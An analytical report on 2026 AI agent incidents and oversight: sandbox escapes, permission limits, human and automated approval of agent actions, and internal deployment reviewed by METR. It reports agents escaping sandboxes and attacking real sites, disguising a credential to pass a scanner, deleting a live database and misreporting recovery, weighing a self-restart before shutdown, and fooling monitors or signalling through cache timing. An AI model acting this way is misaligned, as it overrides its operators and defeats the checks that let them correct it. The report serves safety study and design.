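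In several of the cases, limiting the model's permissions would have prevented a mistake that its instructions did not. Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. In another evaluation, the same model was told to stop before the final step of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. A tool that could not submit forms would have prevented both mistakes. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after losing its practice copy, which could not have happened if it had only had access to the practice copy.

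But blocking forms would not have been enough. Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server through a flaw in a public analysis tool. An agent limited to reading the web still has to send requests, and a badly built website may treat a request as a command. Mythos 5 also found a working access token in a file that a local government's map sends to every visitor's browser, and used the token to query the server directly.

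Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This will make some tests less realistic, but it covers gaps that nobody has thought of yet, which a list of forbidden actions would miss.

### Comparing narrow and wide access

The most useful experiment would give one model the same tasks with narrow and with wide permissions, then measure both the harm it did and the work it finished. The main experiments on the 2026 incidents varied other things, such as the model used. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, when Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. In an imitation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time,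 compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Changing the model had a large effect, but 30% is still far too high for an operator to rely on the model's restraint.

The two sets of original tests allow a very rough comparison of the effect of access. In AISI's tests, with the internet deliberately on, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and most of Anthropic's cyber tests are offline. But the tasks and models differed, and AISI counted lesser actions as well as break-ins. Anthropic's total also includes every run in which a model might have got online, whether or not it did. Access probably accounts for part of the gap, but these figures aren't enough to tell how much.

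### OpenAI takes the internet out of training

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had removed live internet access from the training of all its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, made this part of a wider safety policy. The models practise in what OpenAI calls an offline world, a large collection of saved web pages. They still have browsers and coding tools but can communicate only with approved agents.

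OpenAI's first reason is that the Hugging Face incident showed that sandboxes alone cannot contain highly capable models. It has therefore added virtual machines (simulated computers that keep a program apart from the real one) and barriers at the edge of its networks. The company also considers an offline environment the safest choice given the present state of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). It has concluded that models do not need the live internet for training or for most testing. If that is correct, OpenAI loses little by removing access that was dangerous to everyone else.

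On 20 September, a model training in an environment meant to be offline gained limited access to the internet by exploiting a configuration mistake in DNS, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses. People can easily forget that DNS is an outside connection because networked programs use it so routinely. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and used teams of AI agents to look for other weaknesses.

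Those agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from the monitors. But they found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape from virtual machines. They also found that agents could signal to one another by changing data in a processor's fast memory and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI used the findings to strengthen its defences and resumed training on 1 October.

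The rule applies to training. Once the company starts using a model internally, staff can still give it broader internet access, and protection then depends more on alignment and monitoring.

### What the limits cost and how they fail

Disabling internet access by configuration is cheaper than removing the cables, but a mistake can restore the connection. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that physically separating data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Adler doubted the extra security would justify the cost.

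Even the less demanding measures take substantial resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that stronger isolation caused great cost and delays to its research. Monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. Isolation also makes tests and training less realistic. AISI had enabled internet access because real attackers have it, so an offline test may underestimate what a model can do for them. Offline training may likewise be a poor way for a model to learn about websites that change or respond in unexpected ways.

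At Anthropic, configuration mistakes have been a more common problem than models breaking through a barrier. Its review of recent internal tests found that models had made use of various sandbox mistakes, though none led to a break-in outside. In tests that used its own sandbox software, it found no model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. This is good news because mistakes are easier to look for than unknown flaws. Anthropic now wants testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.

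Testers can also give a model less reason to try to get past a barrier. In three of the four Anthropic incidents, the model had trouble reaching its target or ending its task, and in AISI's worst case, the attack came after other attempts had failed. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every challenge can be solved. This sacrifices almost no usefulness, since an impossible task is usually a mistake.

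Flaws in the barrier itself are harder to deal with. OpenAI uses agents to search for them, but a more capable model may find flaws that today's models miss. OpenAI has therefore reserved computing power for continuous searches and uses the results to decide whether training can safely go ahead.

### When several barriers are better than one

The usual reply to these objections is to use several barriers, so that an agent escapes only if all of them fail at once. If three barriers each fail in one run in 100, and the failures are independent, all three fail together in one run in a million. But if a single mistake disables all three in one run in 1,000, the overall risk rises to about one in 1,000. The operator can then lower the risk most by making that mistake less likely.

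The September breach at OpenAI is a good example of independent safeguards. The network barrier failed, but the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The monitor examined the model's internal activity, reasoning and actions, so a mistake in the DNS settings did not affect it.

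A monitor is less independent if the model can influence its judgement. Anthropic checked which of its newer safeguards would have caught its three main incidents. The filters in Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked all three. But a set of monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's mistaken argument that it was in a simulation, which had overcome its own restraint, misled them too. A rule that blocks every connection to an outside address cannot fail in this way, because it does not depend on the model's reasons.

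Barriers can also share hardware, software or a supplier. OpenAI's agents could signal between two virtual machines if they ran on the same processor. OpenAI and Anthropic both sent models to Irregular for testing, and models from both companies got online and attacked real websites. Each company had its own safety staff, but both relied on an outside firm's configuration. An operator who wants independent barriers should therefore have different people set them up and test each one with the others switched off. No password should open more than one barrier. OpenAI's August redesign follows part of this advice. It aims to stop an agent that takes over one program or supporting service from reaching the internet.

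Greater capability can weaken all the software barriers at once, even if they are very different. A model that is better at finding flaws is a greater threat to the sandbox, the virtual machine and the network controls, and may also be better at misleading a monitor. Past failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how well these barriers will hold against the next model. Physical separation does not depend on the quality of the software, so Adler's doubts about it may become less persuasive as models improve, at least for the riskiest training and tests.

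## Do human approvals hold up in practice?

Operators often give an agent wide access and rely on a person to approve its riskier actions. The online shop, for example, could let its agent prepare refunds but have the software hold the money until an employee clicks "allow". This stops a wrong refund only if the request comes before the payment, the employee understands it and has time to check it, and refusing has little downside for the employee. Otherwise, the approval step gives the shop very little protection, although it still records who clicked.

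An approval of wider permissions has to meet the same conditions, but the effects of a mistake last longer. If an employee wrongly allows one refund, the company loses one payment, but giving the agent the password to the payment account approves every later use of it.

### Two agents that did not ask first

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Stix and colleagues use this deletion as an example of a mild deviation.

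The software did not require Lemkin's approval. The freeze was an instruction that the agent could ignore, and the agent had access to live data during development work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. According to NDTV, the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones to prevent such deletions "categorically". With that separation, an agent that ignored the freeze could have destroyed only development data.

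The agent also reported that Lemkin could not restore the database, but he tried and succeeded. If he had instead had to decide whether to let it rebuild everything from scratch, he would have been relying on false information. The agent's explanation that it had panicked deserves no more trust, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour that does not reflect the actual cause.

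OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, had an approval step, but it made a purchase without the user's approval. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) reports that a journalist asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged it in to his grocery accounts, without considering that they held his credit card details, and walked away from his computer. He learned from his card's app that Operator had spent $31.43. OpenAI said that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

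OpenAI knew before the release that Operator would sometimes fail to ask. In OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company reports a test with 607 tasks in which the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. If each miss is independent, the chance of at least one unapproved action in ten is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%.

The confirmations were still useful. Without safeguards, the model made 13 mistakes in 100 typical tasks, five of them hard to reverse or possibly severe. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. But Operator had to identify when to request confirmation, and a model that misinterprets what its user wants may also misjudge whether it needs permission.

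A separate program could have recognised the checkout page and stopped the purchase. OpenAI already used a similar control on some sensitive sites, such as email services, where Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page. Extending that control to grocery sites would probably have prevented the purchase, since the reporter had walked away.

### Do people understand what they approve?

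When the software does ask, the request may not tell people what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80, users had let every action run without a prompt. In 31, the prompts were uninformative, usually because they showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. These figures cannot show how often approvals fail overall, because people rarely report the ones that work.

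Programmers often overestimate how well they understand their agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, although almost half of the interviewees had described partial understanding or none. Only 48% said they read permission requests carefully, while 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Respondents were probably less careful than they reported, since few people like to admit carelessness.

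Even people who check an agent's work may run the wrong checks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same for every task, although they found far more defects in some tasks than in others. An operator therefore can't judge the quality of a review by the reviewer's confidence.

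Reviewing the finished work may not help either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. An agent could read a file of passwords, send it to a stranger and still write a good repair for the checkout page.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested it in 2023 by having 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. Experience evidently helps, but even the experts did much worse with bad advice, and they could see the whole image, while someone approving a command often sees much less of what matters.

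People can also understand a situation correctly and still make the wrong decision, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June.

### Hundreds of requests a day

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of requests were harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Testing whether people notice dangerous requests requires deliberately planting some.

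Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline fits alarm fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because nearly all turn out to be harmless. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than programmers who were. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that users can do without the prompts. But even if real users did several times better than the testers' 5% catch rate, approvals would still be a weak barrier.

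People are more critical when they review something larger. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some users reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the 39% is better evidence that people pay attention to plans than that they can spot danger.

Time pressure further weakens human review. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. Another described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything." In the survey, 42% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

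Experienced users are more likely to let an agent act without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users give Claude Code full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 past sessions do so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users also interrupt the agent more often, with interruptions rising from 5% of its turns to about 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

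Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Interruptions are a poor replacement for approvals when one command can do permanent damage, because the user may interrupt too late. Most interruptions also don't seem to be about safety. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

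### Why permissions widen

The most obvious reason to widen permissions is to save labour. Each refusal or delay slows the programmer down immediately, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain and may fall on somebody else. As of June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed almost any code to run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

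Wider permissions let people get more done. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted its automated alternative to permission prompts proposed about 25% more code changes. These users chose to switch, so part of the difference may reflect who they were rather than the tool. But the figure still gives managers a reason to switch, and a firm that keeps approving every step has to worry about competitors that don't.

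A record of harmless use makes it feel safe to give an AI tool more freedom. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57% said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its maker, and 34% said they had become less careful about requests over time. The longest stretches of work in Claude Code grew steadily from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic considers growing trust one likely reason.

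Users can reasonably learn from an agent's clean record, but it proves less than people tend to think. If the agent's actions are independent, 300 harmless ones are enough for a user to be fairly sure that it does harm less than 1% of the time, because an agent with a 1% rate would have only a 5% chance of such a record. But an agent that does harm once in 200 actions would have a 22% chance of the same record, and if it took 200 actions a day, it would do harm about once a day. The record also comes from a particular model with particular permissions. Someone who lets an agent write to a live database because it has always read the database safely has no record of what it does with write access.

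### Could an AI system persuade people to grant access?

Stix and colleagues advise operators to plan for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access. Today's models can already change people's minds in experiments. In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either another person or the language model GPT-4. When the model had basic personal information about its opponents, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Without that information, it had no clear advantage over people.

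The debates are limited evidence about trained operators, because the people in them had no reason to guard against the model and lost nothing by changing their minds. An operator can have written rules, colleagues to consult and a job to lose. But operators may also deal with the same agent for months, and they often depend on it for the facts. An agent that requests a password to finish an urgent repair may have far more information about the repair than the person deciding whether to provide it.

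At least one model has tried to pressure someone in a similar position. In the UK test of July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to push a software maintainer to accept its malicious code, but the attempt failed. One failed attempt doesn't show that maintainers can generally resist such pressure, especially from more capable models.

A test of an automated reviewer comes closer to an approval decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that decides whether each of an agent's riskier actions may go ahead. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic chose this design partly so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by arguing that the user had already given implicit approval. When Anthropic added the explanations and outputs back,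 the reviewer got worse at judging actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Persuasion may not be the only reason, because the reviewer also had more text to read.

The same precaution would make sense for human reviewers. The software could show them the user's original request next to a description of what the action will do, taken from a source other than the agent. They could then read the agent's argument if they needed it.

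For now, though, an agent has little need to be persuasive. If people approve 97% of requests and miss most of the dangerous ones, a short, dull request may be more likely to win approval than a clever argument.

### Would fewer approvals be better?

If people tire of prompts, one remedy is to ask them less often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned tasks. One group had to approve every action. For the second, a model let routine actions through and asked about the rest. People in the third set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting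 and reading private information.

| How the group handled permissions | Average requests per person | Unauthorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model screens out routine actions | 10.0 | 54% |
| Users set rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

Fewer approval requests did not make people more careful. The screening model flagged all seven unauthorised actions, but participants approved 46% of them. The group that set its own rules did worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. The "never" rules blocked 31 actions without anyone needing to pay attention. People in all three groups said they felt well in control.

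The experiment was limited because nobody could lose real money and some of the unauthorised actions were ones a reasonable person might welcome. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, for example. Eighteen actions in a few minutes are also probably too few to cause much fatigue, so fewer requests might help more in a long working day than they did here. But the people who approved every action took only about eight seconds over each, so an operator who cuts the number of requests also has to get people to spend more time on the ones that remain.

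One way to do this is to present a whole plan instead of a series of commands. Labeling whether an action can be reversed, as Salerno and colleagues recommend, would also help. In their survey, 77% said they already looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so the label would highlight a distinction people care about.

### Two people, a machine or a fixed limit

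A second human reviewer adds little for routine requests. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Two people who each caught that share independently would together catch about 25%. After 50 requests, when each person catches only 5%, the two would catch about 10%. The gain is even smaller if the second person assumes that the first has checked properly.

Two-person approval is better suited to rare decisions, such as giving an agent a new credential. Both people can take time over these, and an agent would have to mislead both. It works best if the second person has nothing to gain from saying yes, unlike the two managers who share a deadline.

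In Anthropic's experiment, automated review blocked 89% of the planted commands (937 of 1,053), far more than the human testers did. Unlike the testers, it did as well late in a session as at the start. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while they blocked only six that it had let through, so using both would have raised the total only to 943. If the testers had caught the commands it missed at the same rate as the rest, they would have added about 16 rather than six.

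The figures from real work are less impressive. An earlier version of the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. When it missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. But it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, so users had little reason to switch it off. Anthropic warns that the reviewer does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, but the company's own experiment suggests that people who click through routine prompts all day rarely review them carefully.

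An automated reviewer can also fail in the same way every time. Tired people miss different commands on different days, but a flaw in a reviewing model affects every company that uses it. An attacker who finds the flaw can keep exploiting it. Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking Anthropic's reviewer with artificial examples, and Anthropic used the results to cut the reviewer's miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%. It is reasonable to require regular tests of this kind when relying on automated review.

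Fixed limits are the most dependable way to prevent actions that an agent never needs to take. Replit's separation of databases works even when the user is tired or hurried. Anthropic's reviewer is likewise designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside address. But a user can get around this by leaving the automated mode or running the command personally. To prevent this, a company has to put the limit outside the user's control, for example by keeping the required credential on a system that only a separate team can change.

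How a company enforces the limit matters too. Yan also built a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories, so that a "never" rule can block a whole category. In a simulation, the program failed to block 14% of the tools the rule should have covered. A company that withholds the relevant credential from the agent doesn't have to rely on this sorting.

A company can permanently deny agents access to sensitive data and full administrator powers while taking away very little that most of its programmers say they want. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said the same of full administrator powers. The company still needs a quick way to approve genuine exceptions, because people who wait days for permission will look for a way around the limit.

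Human approval is most useful for actions that a company can't forbid and can't undo. These seem to be uncommon. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its models take for business customers and other developers are irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). The estimate comes from its own model, which had access to only part of each customer's system. If it is roughly right, an agent that takes 500 actions in a day would need approval for about four of them, and a person could spend several minutes on each.

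Anthropic argues that governments should not require a human to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company would benefit from the lighter rule, but the experiments support this argument. They don't count against a rule that requires approval only for irreversible actions, as long as software separate from the agent decides which actions are irreversible. Operator was supposed to decide that itself, and it bought the eggs without asking for approval.

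## When is it safe to use a model inside the company that built it?

A company's own staff are usually the first to use its new AI model for practical work. They may have it write code, run experiments or search company documents while nobody outside the company can use it. This internal deployment goes beyond testing because the staff want the results and connect the model to real systems to get them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Apollo Research, 2025) drew attention to internal deployment as a distinct problem.

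A model used internally may lack the protections that the company plans for the public version. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, researchers often work with variants that have no guardrails. A dishonest employee, or an outsider who broke into the company, could use such a model for a cyberattack. Internal models also tend to have wider permissions. OpenAI acknowledged in its November 2026 policy that staff can connect them to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, which a customer's agent would rarely be able to access.

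The model may also help build its successor. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's code. Transformer describes how a model could quietly distort research by changing some numbers or burying inconvenient results. Researchers would find this hard to notice because they don't know the right result in advance. A flaw could then pass into later models, including ones the company sells. Laws in three US states mention internal use but set no minimum standard for it, so the company largely decides for itself when internal use is safe.

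### What METR found at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored agents. METR wanted to know whether agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether agents might try (motive), whether the safeguards would let them succeed (opportunity) and what they were able to do (means).

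To assess motive, METR collected incidents of agents misbehaving and rated each by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its limits and how much it had done to avoid detection. The incidents came from companies' published documents, private reports to METR and METR's own tests. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or seem to finish them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

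80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes how an ordinary task can give an agent a motive to depart from its instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to use an older model and had a password for it, but the account had run out of credit. The agent noted that the scoring program checked only the output, so it went online and used a different model that someone was offering for free. An agent could similarly start a rogue deployment to get more computing power for its task. This motive is less alarming than a drive for lasting power, because the agent would have little reason to keep the deployment going once the task was over.

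METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned Claude to study what opportunities such a model would have. Agents working for an employee could usually use all the employee's normal tools, because stopping to ask for permission would have slowed them down. Some of the tools could start computing jobs in the cloud, and some of those jobs ran outside the system that monitored agents. An agent could have obtained enough unmonitored computing power to run about one copy of a leading model.

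The models' parameters had better protection. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people had to approve access to them. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such rule at Meta.

Rein disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. The company fixed the flaws as he found them, but he suspected that at least 5 to 20 basic ones remained. He still expected Anthropic to catch a misaligned Claude within days, or weeks at most, because doing serious damage takes many steps. Suppose, for illustration, that monitors have an independent 5% chance of detecting each harmful action. Their chance of detecting at least one is then 40% over 10 actions and 92% over 50. A more skilful agent that needed only 10 steps instead of 50 would escape detection much more often. If a flaw hid every action, taking more steps would not make detection any more likely.

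Rein also had an advantage over a model because nobody monitored his notes. METR believes monitors reading them would have caught him almost immediately. The best models at the time had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so they would have left similar notes.

The agents could finish programming work that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check, but they were poor at strategy and stealth. Rein put together 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for defeating Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days online to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in any of its four runs.

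METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. These limits protect a company only if somebody investigates, and a company may fail to do so even when it has the evidence. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff correctly recognised that agents were attacking one of the company's own servers, but let them continue.

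The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, where a METR researcher tried to defeat the monitoring from inside. Nobody had tested the other three companies in the same way, so it would be unfair to treat Anthropic as the weakest of the four.

The companies could also withdraw without public notice and redact non-public information. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not particularly relevant to its main assessment. But the companies had no right to approve the report, and METR stands by its conclusions. These omissions probably make individual companies look somewhat better without changing the overall finding. Companies that refused to take part might well have done worse.

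### Why the risk was low

Anthropic also assesses its own models. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as very low. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from misalignment as low, one step higher. That report covered models up to 15 July. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the most capable of these was available only to Anthropic's staff.

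Anthropic gives this rating because it considers the models unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and very unlikely to have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It also expects its safeguards to prevent most of the harm that a less pervasive misalignment might cause.

METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public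 evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, which makes the criticism more credible.

If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, Anthropic's low risk rating might not apply to its next model, because the company is working to remove the limits that made the last one safe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, suggests that those limits are disappearing quickly. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

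According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR published the November review 16 weeks after the cut-off date for the models it covered. At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those weeks as it used to make in 32. Outside reviewers therefore need to examine models before or during internal use, because a careful review of last summer's models may reveal little about the ones staff are using now.

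Readable reasoning, which METR had counted on in the spring, may also be getting less reliable. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who had all worked on safety at OpenAI, mention in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the reasoning of the company's Astra models became harder for people to monitor. Korbak had looked for the cause.

Even good monitoring protects a company only where staff use it. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report includes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

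### The internal model that OpenAI withdrew and restored

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped its staff from using the model because of how it behaved, and had since restored limited access.

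In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on the public code site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, then published its method. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and later used it in record-breaking entries.

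In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had to solve. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a login credential to get it past the scanner and openly told the user why. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome.

After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small number of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later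 that it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

Starting with limited, monitored use worked well. It revealed problems that OpenAI's tests had missed, and having few users made the model easier to withdraw. OpenAI also paused a tool that its staff liked, accepting that research would slow.

The evidence for bringing the model back is less convincing. The replay covered known failures, and OpenAI gave no figures for how many the safeguards caught. Its idea of low severity is also questionable, since some of the incidents it rated that way did little harm partly because the model's attempts failed. In one, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. In another, it explored other running machines without a good reason and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees.

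The new monitor also lets the user resume a paused session after deciding that the alert was false. A user who has been waiting days for a result may be too quick to dismiss the alert.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises OpenAI for withdrawing the model and describing its failures, but argues that repairing each failure separately leaves the underlying misalignment in place. This objection is strong. The model got around restrictions because doing so helped it complete its tasks, and a more capable successor can be expected to find ways that the new tests don't cover. OpenAI did also train the model to keep following instructions for longer, which goes some way towards the cause.

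OpenAI's repairs did not protect its other work in time. In July, while staff were using the restored model without serious trouble, agents in a separate test attacked Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later extended its monitoring beyond high-risk internal use and major training runs to more work in which models use tools. A company that finds a serious failure in one model should check everywhere else that similar models run before treating the problem as solved.

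Later internal cases have been less clear-cut. Inc. Russia describes an OpenAI model that was helping a researcher when it read on Slack that an update might shut it down. It considered setting up an outside task to restart itself, but decided against it. Instead, it wrote handover notes, warned the researcher, asked for a missing access key, and moved itself to the new system once it had the key. The OpenAI researcher who reported the case did not call this misalignment, but thought such reasoning could make other incidents worse. The model acted reasonably, but it could consider restarting itself only because it had read about the possible shutdown in staff messages. A company can decide whether its agents need access to such messages.

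### What a model has to show before it moves on

OpenAI's November 2026 policy divides a model's life into three stages. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model may reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sandbox without live internet | Isolation |
| Internal use | The internet, Slack, code and company infrastructure, if staff grant access | Alignment tests, safeguards and close monitoring |
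| External use | Whatever customers connect it to | Measures against misuse and misalignment on a large scale |

During internal use, OpenAI's monitors look in particular for attempts to get around security limits or send sensitive data where it should not go. For research work, OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own.

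A safety case would be the strongest evidence for moving to the next stage. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring structured safety documents before a company continues any advanced reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases a goal it is still working towards, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

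These guidelines cover only training, not internal or external use, as The Indian Express points out, so they don't settle how much evidence is enough to give a model access to the company's code. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it trained smaller models, checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. This gives some idea of what it might require before giving that access.

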